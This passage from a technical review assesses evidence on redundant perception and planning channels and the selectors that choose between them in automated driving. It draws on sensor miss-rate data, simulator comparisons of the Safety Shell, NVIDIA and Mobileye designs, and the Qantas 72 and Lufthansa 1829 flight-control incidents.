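The first two cases show that the strongest channel can be wrong while a less capable one is right, even when both rely on lidar. They don't show how often a selector would help, because the paper doesn't report how many errors the channels shared. The researchers lacked the computing power to run the programs at the same time, so they ran them one after another. None of the programs controlled the car. A script drove it straight ahead with a fixed throttle, so the tests don't show whether Apollo would have hit the cyclist or whether Autoware.Auto, outside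 the car park it was built for, would have planned a safe way to avoid the bicycle.

### Camera against lidar

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) have since published a much larger count from real roads in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and noted which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below gives the product of the two individual miss rates.

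| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Across all distances, the correlation between the two sensors' misses is about 0.40. Part of this correlation arises because distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. For objects within 10 metres, the correlation drops to about 0.16, but in every distance band, both sensors miss the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent.

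The sensors do have different weaknesses. Only the camera detected 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks, and Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to the objects' size. Small objects return few lidar points but can still be clear in an image. For pedestrians, only the camera detected 13.7 per cent, only the lidar detected 20.8 per cent, and both missed 37.1 per cent.

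These miss rates don't measure how often the detectors make dangerous errors. Many of the missed objects were far away or hidden. A detection also counts as a miss if its outline, viewed from above, overlaps the real one too little, so a detector that finds a pedestrian but places her slightly wrong may be counted as missing her. Each recorded image is counted separately, so a pedestrian missed in one image counts as a miss even if the detector finds her in the next.

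The detectors still had many errors in common. When the lidar detector missed an object within 10 metres, the camera detector also missed it in a third of cases. Over all distances, the figure was 78 per cent. The two-channel calculation of failure rates used a shared fraction of 5 per cent. That value could still be right for dangerous errors, but these measurements do not support it.

Separate sensors also help less when one cause affects both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera and a radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested ten perception models, most of which combine sensors, and found them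 especially vulnerable when two sensors delivered corrupted data at once. Two channels that combine data from the same camera and lidar would share that vulnerability, however different their software is.

These measurements suggest that giving channels different inputs reduces shared failures more than training them on separate data, which in turn helps more than using different architectures. This order is tentative because no experiment here varied all three on the same driving scenes. The camera and lidar detectors differ in their architectures as well as their sensors, and the comparison of training data used letters and small photographs. Giving each channel its own type of sensor also leaves it with less information for driving than it could have had.

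Nearly all these counts concern detection, not planning. A shared detection error may be harmless, as when two channels miss the same parked bicycle but both pass it safely. Two channels can also detect every object correctly and still both pull out in front of a lorry because they misjudge its speed. To count the dangerous errors that channels share, researchers have to let the plans control the car and record whether it hits anything.

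## Simulated driving and bench tests of selectors

To find out whether a selector prevents collisions, researchers have to let it control a car, impair one or more channels, and record what happens. Most published tests of this kind use simulators. In the most detailed test, Hanselaar and colleagues ran two versions of the Safety Shell and four other designs in the same scenes. Tests on real computers have mainly examined crashed programs and lost connections.

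### Six designs and ten errors

The simulated cars had the following designs:

- **Single channel**, with no checks.
- **Doer/checker**, in which a second world model tests the plan and the car brakes fully if the plan fails.
- **Merged free space**, in which one planner uses only the space that two world models both report as free. A checker and a braking fallback remain in place.
- **Three world models, one planner.** The car brakes if the plan would violate the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules, in any of the three.
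- **Safety Shell with two channels.**
- **Safety Shell with three channels**, the third with the 50 km/h limit mentioned earlier.

The researchers scripted ten errors.

| Test | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | The channel expects a car in the next lane to stop behind an obstacle, but it swerves into the lane |
| 2 | The channel misses a pedestrian walking in the lane |
| 3 | The channel misses an oncoming car during a left turn |
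| 4, 5 | The channel places a pedestrian too far from the junction (4) or from the lane (5) |
| 6, 7 | The channel detects the merging car (6) or the pedestrian in the lane (7) but plans a dangerous path anyway |
| 8 | One channel misses a pedestrian and the other misses a car |
| 9, 10 | The second channel reports a ghost pedestrian in the lane (9) or at a junction (10) |

Apart from these errors, every world model was accurate and correctly predicted all movements for the next three seconds. Most tests consisted of 18 runs, one at each whole-number speed from 8 to 25 m/s (29 to 90 km/h). Hanselaar and colleagues counted collisions, and they measured availability by counting the journeys that reached the goal within a reasonable time.

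### One impaired channel

In the first set of runs, only the first channel had the error, which lasted the whole run. The single-channel car crashed in 78 per cent of the runs in test 1 and in every run of tests 2 to 7. None of the other cars crashed, but they differed greatly in how many journeys they completed.

| Journeys completed | Test 1 | Tests 2 and 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Tests 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
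| Single channel | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doer/checker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Merged free space | not tested | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Three world models, one planner | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros for the doer/checker partly reflect a modelling decision. In the simulation, automated driving ends permanently as soon as this car's checker intervenes. The car with three world models and one planner also responds to danger mainly by braking, but it can then continue. It completed every journey except those in tests 2 and 7, where a pedestrian stayed in the lane. A doer/checker that could resume its journey might have done about as well.

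Tests 2 and 7 therefore show most clearly what a second planner adds. The Safety Shell passed the pedestrian, while the car with three world models and one planner could not find a way around her. The merged free-space car also passed her in test 2, because its second world model gave the planner her position. In test 7, the planner itself caused the danger, and the merged car had to stop. So in the tests run on both designs, the two-channel Safety Shell completed more journeys than the merged design only when the planner had caused the danger.

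Some completed journeys were uncomfortable because they included emergency braking. In test 1, both versions of the Safety Shell avoided it only at the two speeds below 10 m/s, out of 18 tested. In tests 2 to 7 they never needed it. The slow third channel did not delay the three-channel car in any of these runs, because the selector always preferred the second channel.

### The same error in two channels

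The results changed when the researchers gave the first and second channels the same error. Each cell below shows the share of runs with a collision, followed by the share of journeys completed.

| Collisions / completed | Test 1 | Tests 2 and 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Tests 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 78% / 22% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Doer/checker | 72% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
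| Merged free space | not tested | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Three world models, one planner | 0% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 72% / 28% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 50% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 94% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

With a shared perception error, the two-channel Safety Shell was hardly safer than a single channel. It crashed in 13 of the 18 runs in test 1, compared with 14 for the single channel, and in all 72 runs of tests 2 to 5. Both world models contained the same mistake, so the cross-channel tests passed the dangerous plans.

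Shared planning errors were much less harmful. In tests 6 and 7, both planners proposed dangerous paths, but the world models were correct and revealed the danger, so the car braked in time. In test 6, braking also opened a gap to the merging car, and the ordinary planner could then continue. In test 7, the pedestrian remained in the way and neither planner could get past her.

Neither the three-channel Safety Shell nor the car with three world models and only one planner had any collisions. The third world model therefore accounts for the safety, while the additional planners allowed the Safety Shell to complete all but one journey. It failed in test 1 at 90 km/h because its third channel was too slow to reach the goal in time. On this evidence, a manufacturer concerned only with avoiding collisions could add a third perception system and leave out the other planners.

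The third channel prevented collisions in these runs because the researchers never impaired it. If all three channels had missed the pedestrian, the three-channel car would presumably have crashed as the single-channel car did. The zero collision rate shows how the selector behaves when one channel is sound, but not how often one will be sound on the road. The real-road counts of objects missed by both camera and lidar give reason for caution about that.

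### Late detections and different blind spots

In a variation of tests 2 and 3, the first channel never detected the object and the second detected it only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before the expected impact. To stop in time for an object standing in the lane, a car must begin full braking at 8 m/s² at least v/16 seconds before the expected impact, where v is its speed in metres per second. For the three speeds in this variation, that is 0.5 seconds at 8 m/s, 1.1 seconds at 17 m/s and 1.6 seconds at 25 m/s. At 25 m/s, even the longest warning would be too short for braking alone to prevent a collision.

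The two-channel Safety Shell crashed less often than the doer/checker at every detection time, because its emergency braking can follow either channel's path. It braked along the second channel's path, which curved away from the pedestrian, while the doer/checker braked in a straight line. The Safety Shell was about as safe as the merged free-space car. However, the scene favoured swerving, because the pedestrian stood only slightly in the car's path and a small sideways movement was enough. The two designs with a third world model had no collisions, since that model contained the pedestrian from the start.

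In Test 8, the earlier case in which each channel misses a different object, the two-channel Safety Shell had to brake hard before it could continue. The merged free-space car, whose single planner worked around both objects, drove past them fairly comfortably. With a third, unimpaired channel, the Safety Shell came close to that result. When channels miss different things, combining their world models before planning can therefore be better than choosing among their finished plans.

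### Ghost objects

In tests 9 and 10, the second channel reported a pedestrian who wasn't there. The ghost lasted for the whole run or appeared only around the time of the expected impact. The table shows the share of journeys completed and the peak braking, averaged over all speeds. (In the published results, the braking rows carry the names of other errors, but their test numbers identify them as the ghost tests.)

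| | Test 9: ghost in the lane | Test 10: ghost at a left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Doer/checker | 0%, 8 m/s² | 0%, 8 m/s² |
| Merged free space | 100%, 0.6 m/s² | 100%, 3.5 m/s² |
| Three world models, one planner | 0%, 8 m/s² | 89%, 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 100%, 0.2 m/s² | 100%, 3.6 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 100%, 0.2 m/s² | 100%, 3.6 m/s² |

The moderate braking in test 10 probably had little to do with the ghost, because the single-channel car, which had no ghost in its world model, braked about as hard to make the turn.

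The car with three world models and one planner avoided every collision in the earlier tests, but here adding a world model without adding a planner made it brake at full force for a pedestrian who didn't exist. The merged free-space car did almost as well as the Safety Shell, so these tests give little reason to prefer one over the other.

The tests also included only one ghost at a time, and the car could drive around it. They therefore did not cover the deadlocks discussed earlier, and Hanselaar and colleagues left the question of how likely those deadlocks are to later work.

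### How far the comparison carries

The researchers who invented the Safety Shell also programmed its rivals, chose the scenes and set the thresholds by hand. This gave them many opportunities to favour their own design unintentionally, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Some of their choices favoured the rivals. For example, they gave the checker a world model as good as the main one, although a checker's is normally simpler.

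The channels also weren't really diverse, which is a more serious limitation. Their planners came from the same MATLAB example, and their world models were identical apart from the scripted errors. The selector therefore never had to handle the many small, harmless disagreements that different driving programs produce. In the two-channel formula for failure rates, these runs correspond to a selector that catches every error the channels don't share, which a real selector is unlikely to do.

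The runs are also not fully independent, because a deterministic scene will usually end the same way at 14 m/s as at 15 m/s. Eighteen successes are therefore closer to one success at a range of speeds than to 18 separate confirmations. The scenes were short, most errors lasted throughout, and the vehicle model was so basic that Hanselaar and colleagues drew only relative conclusions about comfort. They call it a "fallacy" to generalise from their study to all possible driving scenarios.

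### Later tests with complete driving programs

A follow-up by the same group, *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving*, addressed some of these problems with a method for more extensive testing in a realistic simulator. Selva Kumar identifies the simulator as CARLA and says the channels were several different driving programs. The abstract reports a significant increase in safety and availability over the individual channels but gives no figure.

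This comparison differs from the one in 2023. It supports the claim that switching between channels can be better than always using the same channel. It doesn't show whether a doer/checker or a merged free-space design built from the same programs would have done as well.

The results also may not apply to other versions of Daruma. Selva Kumar describes the Safety Shell as Daruma's first implementation in MATLAB and notes that NXP's own C++ version uses a different set of algorithms. On NXP's technology blog, Terechko presents a video of Daruma in CARLA as evidence of better safety and availability, but this evidence is weak because the video comes from a developer and includes no measurements.

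The 2025 experiment with LAV and Transfuser suggests which errors a selector would encounter, although it did not test a selector's choices. Across six routes, the software that Hanselaar and colleagues used attributed 125 contributing issues to the following causes.

| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Motion planning | 67 |
| World model | 49 |
| Position of the car | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

If planning problems are more common than perception problems, that is good for selectors, because in the 2023 tests a correct world model always exposed a dangerous plan in time. But the counts are uncertain because LAV's world model is over-cautious. A sound plan can look like a planning error if it passes through an object that LAV wrongly reports, so the software may have counted some perception errors as planning errors.

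Besides the crash mentioned earlier, Selva Kumar's runs included a route on which the car left the road and got stuck briefly. The thesis did not evaluate the choice of channel, so these events provide little evidence about the selector. Neither the Safety Shell nor Daruma appears to have a published test in a real vehicle.

### Switching between learned and rule-based planners

Motion planning researchers have built a narrower kind of selector, which chooses between a rule-based planner and a machine-learned one. They often test these combinations on nuPlan, a benchmark that recreates recorded traffic scenes in simulation. The simulator supplies the positions of other road users, so both planners start from the same world model. The tests therefore resemble tests 6 and 7 of the Safety Shell comparison, in which perception was correct and only the plans could be wrong.

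Many of these combinations build on PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the nuPlan challenge in 2023. At each step, it generates 15 proposals with different target speeds and simulates each for four seconds, assuming other road users keep a constant velocity. It scores them on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, then follows the best one. It cannot change lanes, which makes it overly conservative.

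*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) combines this planner with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The policy takes control only when all 15 of the planner's proposals score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or fail to make progress. The rule-based planner drives by default, and its scores determine when the policy takes over. As described, the switching rule doesn't score the learned policy's action before the handover.

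Counting a lack of progress as failure may put the learned policy in control when waiting might be the right response. If a pedestrian is blocking the lane, the faster proposals hit her and the slowest may make too little progress, so every proposal could score zero and the learned policy would take over. Its training rewarded it for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal. The same work describes it as prone to overfitting to the road users in its training, so it may behave less well around unfamiliar ones.

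*SAH-Drive* (2025) switches more freely. It pairs PDM-Closed with a learned planner, a diffusion model that generates several possible trajectories from random noise. Switching depends on a rule that compares scores, a rule based on the type of scenario, and a "decision neuron", a small unit that adapts through a learning rule borrowed from neuroscience. The learned planner was active 6.7 per cent of the time in a regular scenario and 43.3 per cent in a rare one. This suggests that the switching responds to the situation, but it doesn't establish that the learned planner was the better choice each time.

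Of these two designs, only *SAH-Drive* has a learning component that helps determine when to switch. But a single adaptive unit can't perceive the road independently, so it isn't comparable to a third channel with its own world model. In the reinforcement-learning combination, the rule-based scorer alone determines the choice. If it wrongly predicts that a car will keep its speed, no other component can catch the error.

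Combining planners has nevertheless raised benchmark scores. *Mosaic* (2026), a framework for combining learned and rule-based planners, reports the best results so far on nuPlan, whether or not the simulated traffic reacts to the car. In its survey of earlier results, learned planners improved substantially once researchers added a rule-based component. In some of these systems, however, that component corrects the learned planner's output instead of selecting between planners.

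Part of the advantage may come from the simulated traffic. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made other road users react more realistically, the scores of the rule-based planners fell, as did the score of a hybrid that used rules to post-process its output. A scorer that assumes constant velocity will make more mistakes when other drivers brake, yield or accelerate in response to the car. This problem did not arise in the Safety Shell's simulations, where the channels' three-second predictions were accurate.

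### Failover on real computers

Hardware tests show whether a working channel can take control quickly when another fails. NXP and Real-Time Innovations, a supplier of communication software, built a demonstrator in which Autoware.Auto parks a simulated car while real vehicle processors run a safety checker. The demonstrator has a main channel and a fallback rather than equal channels.

Much of the switching happens in the network. Each channel sends its commands with a priority, and the actuators accept only the highest-priority sender that is still active. The fallback sends commands continuously, so they get through automatically if the main channel stops sending. If the main channel keeps sending but misses a deadline or sends values outside the permitted range, the safety checker can activate a healthy sender with a higher priority. A selector among equal channels could use the same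 mechanism by giving the chosen channel the highest priority at each step.

NXP injected software crashes, a loss of power and a loss of the network connection. It describes the handover as seamless but does not report how long it took. Even a short delay matters more on a motorway than in a car park. The following distances show how far a car travels during one step of the simulated Safety Shell, during the time limit for BMW's two-channel system, and during the slowest recovery from the hardware faults that Stoffel simulated.

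| Handover time | At 10 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (one Safety Shell step) | 0.3 m | 1.4 m | 3.6 m |
| 0.2 s (BMW's limit) | 0.6 m | 2.8 m | 7.2 m |
| 3.2 s (Stoffel's slowest recovery) | 8.9 m | 44 m | 116 m |

A parking demonstrator therefore provides little evidence about motorway driving. At walking pace, a car can also simply stop when a handover fails.

All the failures that NXP injected interrupted a channel's messages, so the selector could detect them without examining a plan. In the Safety Shell simulations, the channels made driving errors but their computers never failed. None of these tests combined the two kinds of failure, though a real car could face both at once. For example, if channel A misses a pedestrian just as channel B loses power, a three-channel selector has to rely on channel C alone to show that A's plan is unsafe and to provide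 a safe one.

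## Evidence from vehicles and aircraft in service

In those simulations and bench tests, researchers chose which errors occurred and when. Vehicles in service make unplanned errors, but public records rarely show how a selector responded to them. Test reports from California indicate which kinds of error are common, and manufacturers outline how their current products use parallel channels. The most detailed accounts of selection failures come from airliners, where investigators could reconstruct the logic from flight recorders.

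### Takeovers on Californian roads

California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, in which automated driving ends and a person takes over. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and could use over 90 per cent of them. Functional insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. In another group, the system correctly ended automated driving by itself without creating a hazard.

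The ratio depends partly on how companies write their reports. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where the company clearly claimed one, and they found many descriptions ambiguous. If a perception process crashed and the company wrote only that the car had failed to detect a vehicle, they would probably have counted the event as an insufficiency. The figures also come from prototypes of five years ago, so they may not hold for the end-to-end networks now entering production.

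The same group's review of road-test videos, described earlier, showed a similar mix of errors. Problems with world models and motion plans were the most common in both datasets. The videos contain one deficient scenario for roughly every nine minutes of footage, but that isn't a failure rate, because people choose which drives to film and publish.

Fu and colleagues also noted that a wrong map or weather classification typically persists, a wrong prediction of another road user's path is usually brief, and missed objects and ghosts can be either. A selector that waits before switching can therefore outlast many wrong predictions, but waiting does not help when the map is wrong.

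Disengagement counts are a poor measure of risk. Cautious test drivers take over sooner than relaxed ones, and a company can lower its count by testing on easier roads. After a takeover, nobody learns whether a collision would have happened without it. The counts also leave out errors that the driver doesn't notice.

Even a low disengagement rate can produce many disengagements across a large fleet. In 2017 Waymo reported 0.178 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one every 5,600 miles. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) cautions that such a figure is less impressive in context because a few faults in testing can have drastic effects at the scale of a product. At Waymo's 2017 rate, 100,000 cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would produce 178,000 disengagements a year.

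The main gap for a selector is that neither the reports nor the videos show what the separate channels inside a vehicle were doing. If a driver takes over because the car missed a pedestrian, the record doesn't show whether another channel had detected the pedestrian. Engineers therefore can't use these records to estimate the shared fraction of errors, which dominated the earlier two-channel calculation. Fu and colleagues noticed that the types and frequency of errors varied between companies, and hypothesized that different channels could compensate for one another's errors. But the companies' cars drove in different places and traffic, which may explain part of the variation.

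### NVIDIA's learned and classical stacks

NVIDIA sells driving software called DRIVE AV, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says it combines two software stacks. One is a conventional, "safety-certified" stack for perception and planning. The other is an end-to-end neural network built on Alpamayo, a model that links vision, language and driving actions. The company offers DRIVE AV for automation levels from "Level 2++", its label for extended supervised driving, to Level 4.

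NVIDIA says its end-to-end stack does the "core driving" while the classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails, which suggests that the end-to-end stack is the primary. Two of the company's executives have described the choice between the stacks differently. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in early 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler classical stack when confidence is low, as reported in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*. Sarah Tariq, who heads the driving software, said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the end-to-end stack's, as paraphrased in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026).

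In Huang's version, the learned stack is a primary that drives until the evaluator's confidence in it drops too low. Tariq's version is closer to a selector among equals because both plans compete, although it strongly favours one of them. The difference matters if the learned stack misses a pedestrian and reports high confidence that the road is clear. An evaluator that relied on that confidence would leave the learned stack in control, but one that tested both plans in the classical stack's world model could detect the danger.

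NVIDIA's descriptions don't specify which of these the evaluator does, what thresholds it uses, how often control changes, or what the car does when both plans look dangerous. If the learned stack provides no readable world model, the evaluator can run only two cross-channel tests, one of each plan against the classical world model. Nothing would then check the classical stack's own perception.

RoboHorizon reports that both stacks in the CLA run on a single chip, NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin. If so, one hardware failure could disable both. NVIDIA claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution for the car and mentions hardware redundancy in its design, but a second planner on the same chip protects mainly against software errors. A supervising driver can partly compensate for this weakness. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes a Level 4 car with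 the same two stacks side by side, meant to support robotaxi services. At Level 4, no attentive driver is available to take over difficult decisions, so the evaluator's undisclosed rules matter more.

### Mobileye's cameras, radar and lidar

Mobileye instead divides its systems by sensor type. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), it announced two completely separate self-driving systems, which it argued would make automated vehicles safer and quicker to deploy. One development car drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Each subsystem has to sense every element of the scene and build a full world model. In the usual arrangement, according to Mobileye, each type of sensor covers only some elements and the software fuses the data into one model.

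The two subsystems don't have equal standing when they share a car. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the camera subsystem is the "backbone" of the production vehicle, and radar and lidar are added to increase safety and the time between failures. Driving each subsystem in its own car can show how often each one fails, but not how often both would fail in the same place. The earlier camera and lidar counts suggest that they would share more misses than if their failures were independent.

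Mobileye has since presented a scheme called primary-guardian-fallback, in which the guardian judges the primary's plan and the fallback drives if the guardian rejects it. A failure requires errors in at least two subsystems, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a summary of a 2025 talk. Checking the possible combinations of errors confirms this.

| Primary's plan | Guardian | Fallback's plan | Outcome |
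|---|---|---|---|
| safe | accepts | safe or dangerous | safe |
| safe | rejects | safe | safe |
| safe | rejects | dangerous | dangerous |
| dangerous | rejects | safe | safe |
| dangerous | rejects | dangerous | dangerous |
| dangerous | accepts | safe or dangerous | dangerous |

If each part independently makes an error 1 per cent of the time, the outcome is dangerous about 0.03 per cent of the time, the same as for a majority vote among three channels. Like the vote, the scheme loses most of its benefit if the parts tend to make errors at the same time.

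Mobileye therefore designates a primary, and the guardian is closer to a checker than to a selector among equals. The public descriptions don't show which sensors the guardian uses or how strict it is. According to unofficial notes by kvynlim, the car follows the more conservative response when the two world models disagree, so a hazard in either model is enough to make it act. If that is right, much of the decision happens before planning, as in the merged free-space design, and a false detection in either model can slow the car. The notes are not company documentation, so this account needs confirmation.

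### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three data units supplied sensor readings to its three primary flight control computers. One unit began sending brief, grossly incorrect values, or spikes, for all its measurements. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the aircraft's nose down, and a second pitch-down followed. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators.

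The trouble came from the reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down automatically. Each computer processed the three readings as follows.

1. It compared them with their median 25 times a second. If one differed by more than a threshold for over a second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
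2. It normally calculated with the average of readings 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this average could change.
3. If reading 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, it kept the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, it accepted the current average of readings 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with the median or limiting its change. It then went back to the normal calculation.

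For most measurements, the computers used the median. The designers avoided it here because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can give misleading readings, and they would outvote sensor 1 even if it was the most accurate. The rule the designers devised to deal with this shared error contained the weakness.

The first spike in reading 1 was too short to trigger a rejection, but it started the 1.2-second hold. Another spike was present when the hold ended, and the computer accepted it. With reading 1 at 50.6° and reading 2 at 2.3°, the average jumped to about 26°. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulation in which this false average lasted about 0.4 seconds. Two protective functions together moved the elevators by 10°, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's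 pitch. Since only one unit was faulty, a plain median would have ignored the spikes.

The system then switched control from one computer to another several times.

| Time | Event | Computer in charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 04:42:27 | First pitch-down | 1 |
| 04:42:29 | Fault message for computer 1 | 3 |
| 04:42:30 | Fault message for computer 3 | 2 |
| 04:44:31 | Crew resets computer 3 | 2 |
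| 04:45:08 | Second pitch-down | 2 |
| 04:45:09 | Fault message for computer 2 | 3 |
| 04:45:10 | Fault message for computer 3 | 1, with fewer protections |

The ATSB attributes these messages to a difference in timing. Each computer has two halves that calculate the same commands and check each other. Because the halves read the sensor data at slightly different moments, they briefly got different results around a spike, and the system treated the mismatch as a fault. This is an example of the replica indeterminism described earlier.

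Switching did not prevent the second pitch-down, because computer 2 processed the same bad data with the same algorithm. The last switch had the useful side effect of putting the aircraft into a simpler control mode without the high angle-of-attack protection, because computer 1 could no longer run the normal mode. In the simulation that matched the second pitch-down, this limited the elevator movement to 6 degrees.

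The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm afterwards. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. European certification guidance allowed failures that seriously injure a small proportion of the people on board to occur up to once in 10 million hours, so a selection rule with this flaw could arguably still have met the numerical target. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would take almost four years to accumulate 28 million hours.

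Formal proof could have found such a sequence only if the model had included it. The earlier proof from NXP and Eindhoven covers only permanent faults, so it would have left the sequence out.

### Lufthansa Flight 1829

The ATSB also described a weakness that played no part in the Qantas accident. If two angle-of-attack readings were wrong by a similar amount at the same time, the A330's computers would reject the correct one. Airbus had recognised this during development and considered such a double failure "extremely improbable", a category for events expected less than once in a billion flight hours. In November 2014, two sensors did fail together on a Lufthansa A321, whose computers used different logic with a similar weakness.

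According to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), the A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. About eight minutes later, at roughly 19,500 feet and −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 of the three froze, and their readings stayed at about 4.5°. Each value was plausible by itself, and the two agreed. The computers compared all three readings with their average and would reject one that deviated too far. They used only readings 1 and 2 for their calculations as long as both were available.

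The frozen readings became dangerous because the angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster. At 08:03:52 this limit had dropped to 4.2°, and the co-pilot, who had noticed unusual speed indications, switched off the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the readings could have exceeded the limit by up to one degree without activating the protection, but with it off, the protection activated immediately and commanded the nose down.

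The co-pilot pulled back on the sidestick, by up to three quarters of its travel, yet the aircraft reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled back fully. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet.

The descent started because the calculation used only the two frozen readings, which the correct reading could not override. The computers didn't reject the correct sensor's data until 08:04:54, 62 seconds after the nose-down order, so the rejection did not start the descent.

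To keep the aircraft level, the crew had to hold the sidestick back by more than half its travel. At 08:36 they turned off data unit 3, the one with the correct reading. This changed nothing, so they turned it back on. Technicians on the ground, who had received the three readings, then suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. At 08:59, 55 minutes after the descent had begun, the crew turned off unit 2. The system switched to a simpler control mode without the stall protection, and the autopilot worked again.

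Airbus then told crews to turn off two of the three data units if the protection activated wrongly, so that the aircraft would leave the control mode that depended on them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory, and its later directive *AD 2015-0087* (2015) addressed the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors. When the manufacturer examined the A321's three sensors with the BFU present, it found no dirt, damage or defect that explained the blockage, so an inspection on the ground might not have revealed the shared weakness.

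### From sensor readings to driving plans

These two case reports can't show how often selection fails, but they do show mechanisms that aren't specific to aircraft. Cold air froze two sensors, much as low sun might blind two cameras, and in both situations the outputs match because they share a cause. The bad readings on both aircraft carried no warning, so a selector that relied on heartbeats, error flags and checksums would probably have accepted them.

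The Qantas sequence also shows a risk of selectors that switch controllers at signs of a fault. Control moved between computers that shared inputs and an algorithm, so each replacement had the same problem. Diverse driving channels are less exposed to this, but two that share a camera could behave similarly.

The Safety Shell's rule might have done no better than voting on these two flights, so they don't by themselves show that a selector should avoid voting. As a rough comparison, each sensor can stand for a world model that either reports a risk of stalling or doesn't. One of three reported that risk on the Qantas flight and two of three on the Lufthansa flight. The Safety Shell's rule rejects a plan if even one world model reports a risk, so it would have rejected level flight both times. The option to wait would not have helped with a reading of 50.6°, which indicated that the danger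 was already present. A median would have handled the Qantas spikes but would have picked a frozen value on the Lufthansa flight. Requiring all three sensors to report a risk would have kept both aircraft level, but then one sensor stuck at a low angle could hide a real stall.

These events differ from AI driving in two ways. Angle of attack is a single number, so the computers could take an average or a median, but trajectories can't be combined this way. Sensor data errors like those in the Qantas case were also extremely rare, with three known occurrences in 128 million hours of operation of that type of data unit. The road tests suggest that driving channels make errors far more often. A selector that fails only when an error coincides with a rare timing condition would therefore have many more opportunities to fail in a car.

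The greatest difference is the time available. The Lufthansa crew could lose 4,000 feet, check the aircraft's speed against a handbook and exchange messages with technicians for half an hour. In the pedestrian scene, the car reaches her in two seconds. A driverless car also has no crew to recognise that two matching outputs are wrong and turn one of them off. The selector would have to do this, and the Safety Shell's published rules don't provide for it.

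### Incidents that involve a switch

In the closest recent case, again involving an aircraft, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in cruise near Tampa on 30 October 2025. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, the movement lasted four to five seconds and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". The ELACs are the two computers that control the elevators and ailerons. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the American investigators' preliminary findings in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

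Airbus gave operators another explanation, reproduced by AeroInside, that attributed the event to a vulnerability to solar flares in one version of the computer's hardware and software. Airbus had them change the software. The two accounts are compatible. A computer with corrupted data may have moved the elevators, and switching to another computer could then have ended the problem. The handover itself could also have contributed if the new computer started from a different state. These preliminary accounts don't settle which happened.

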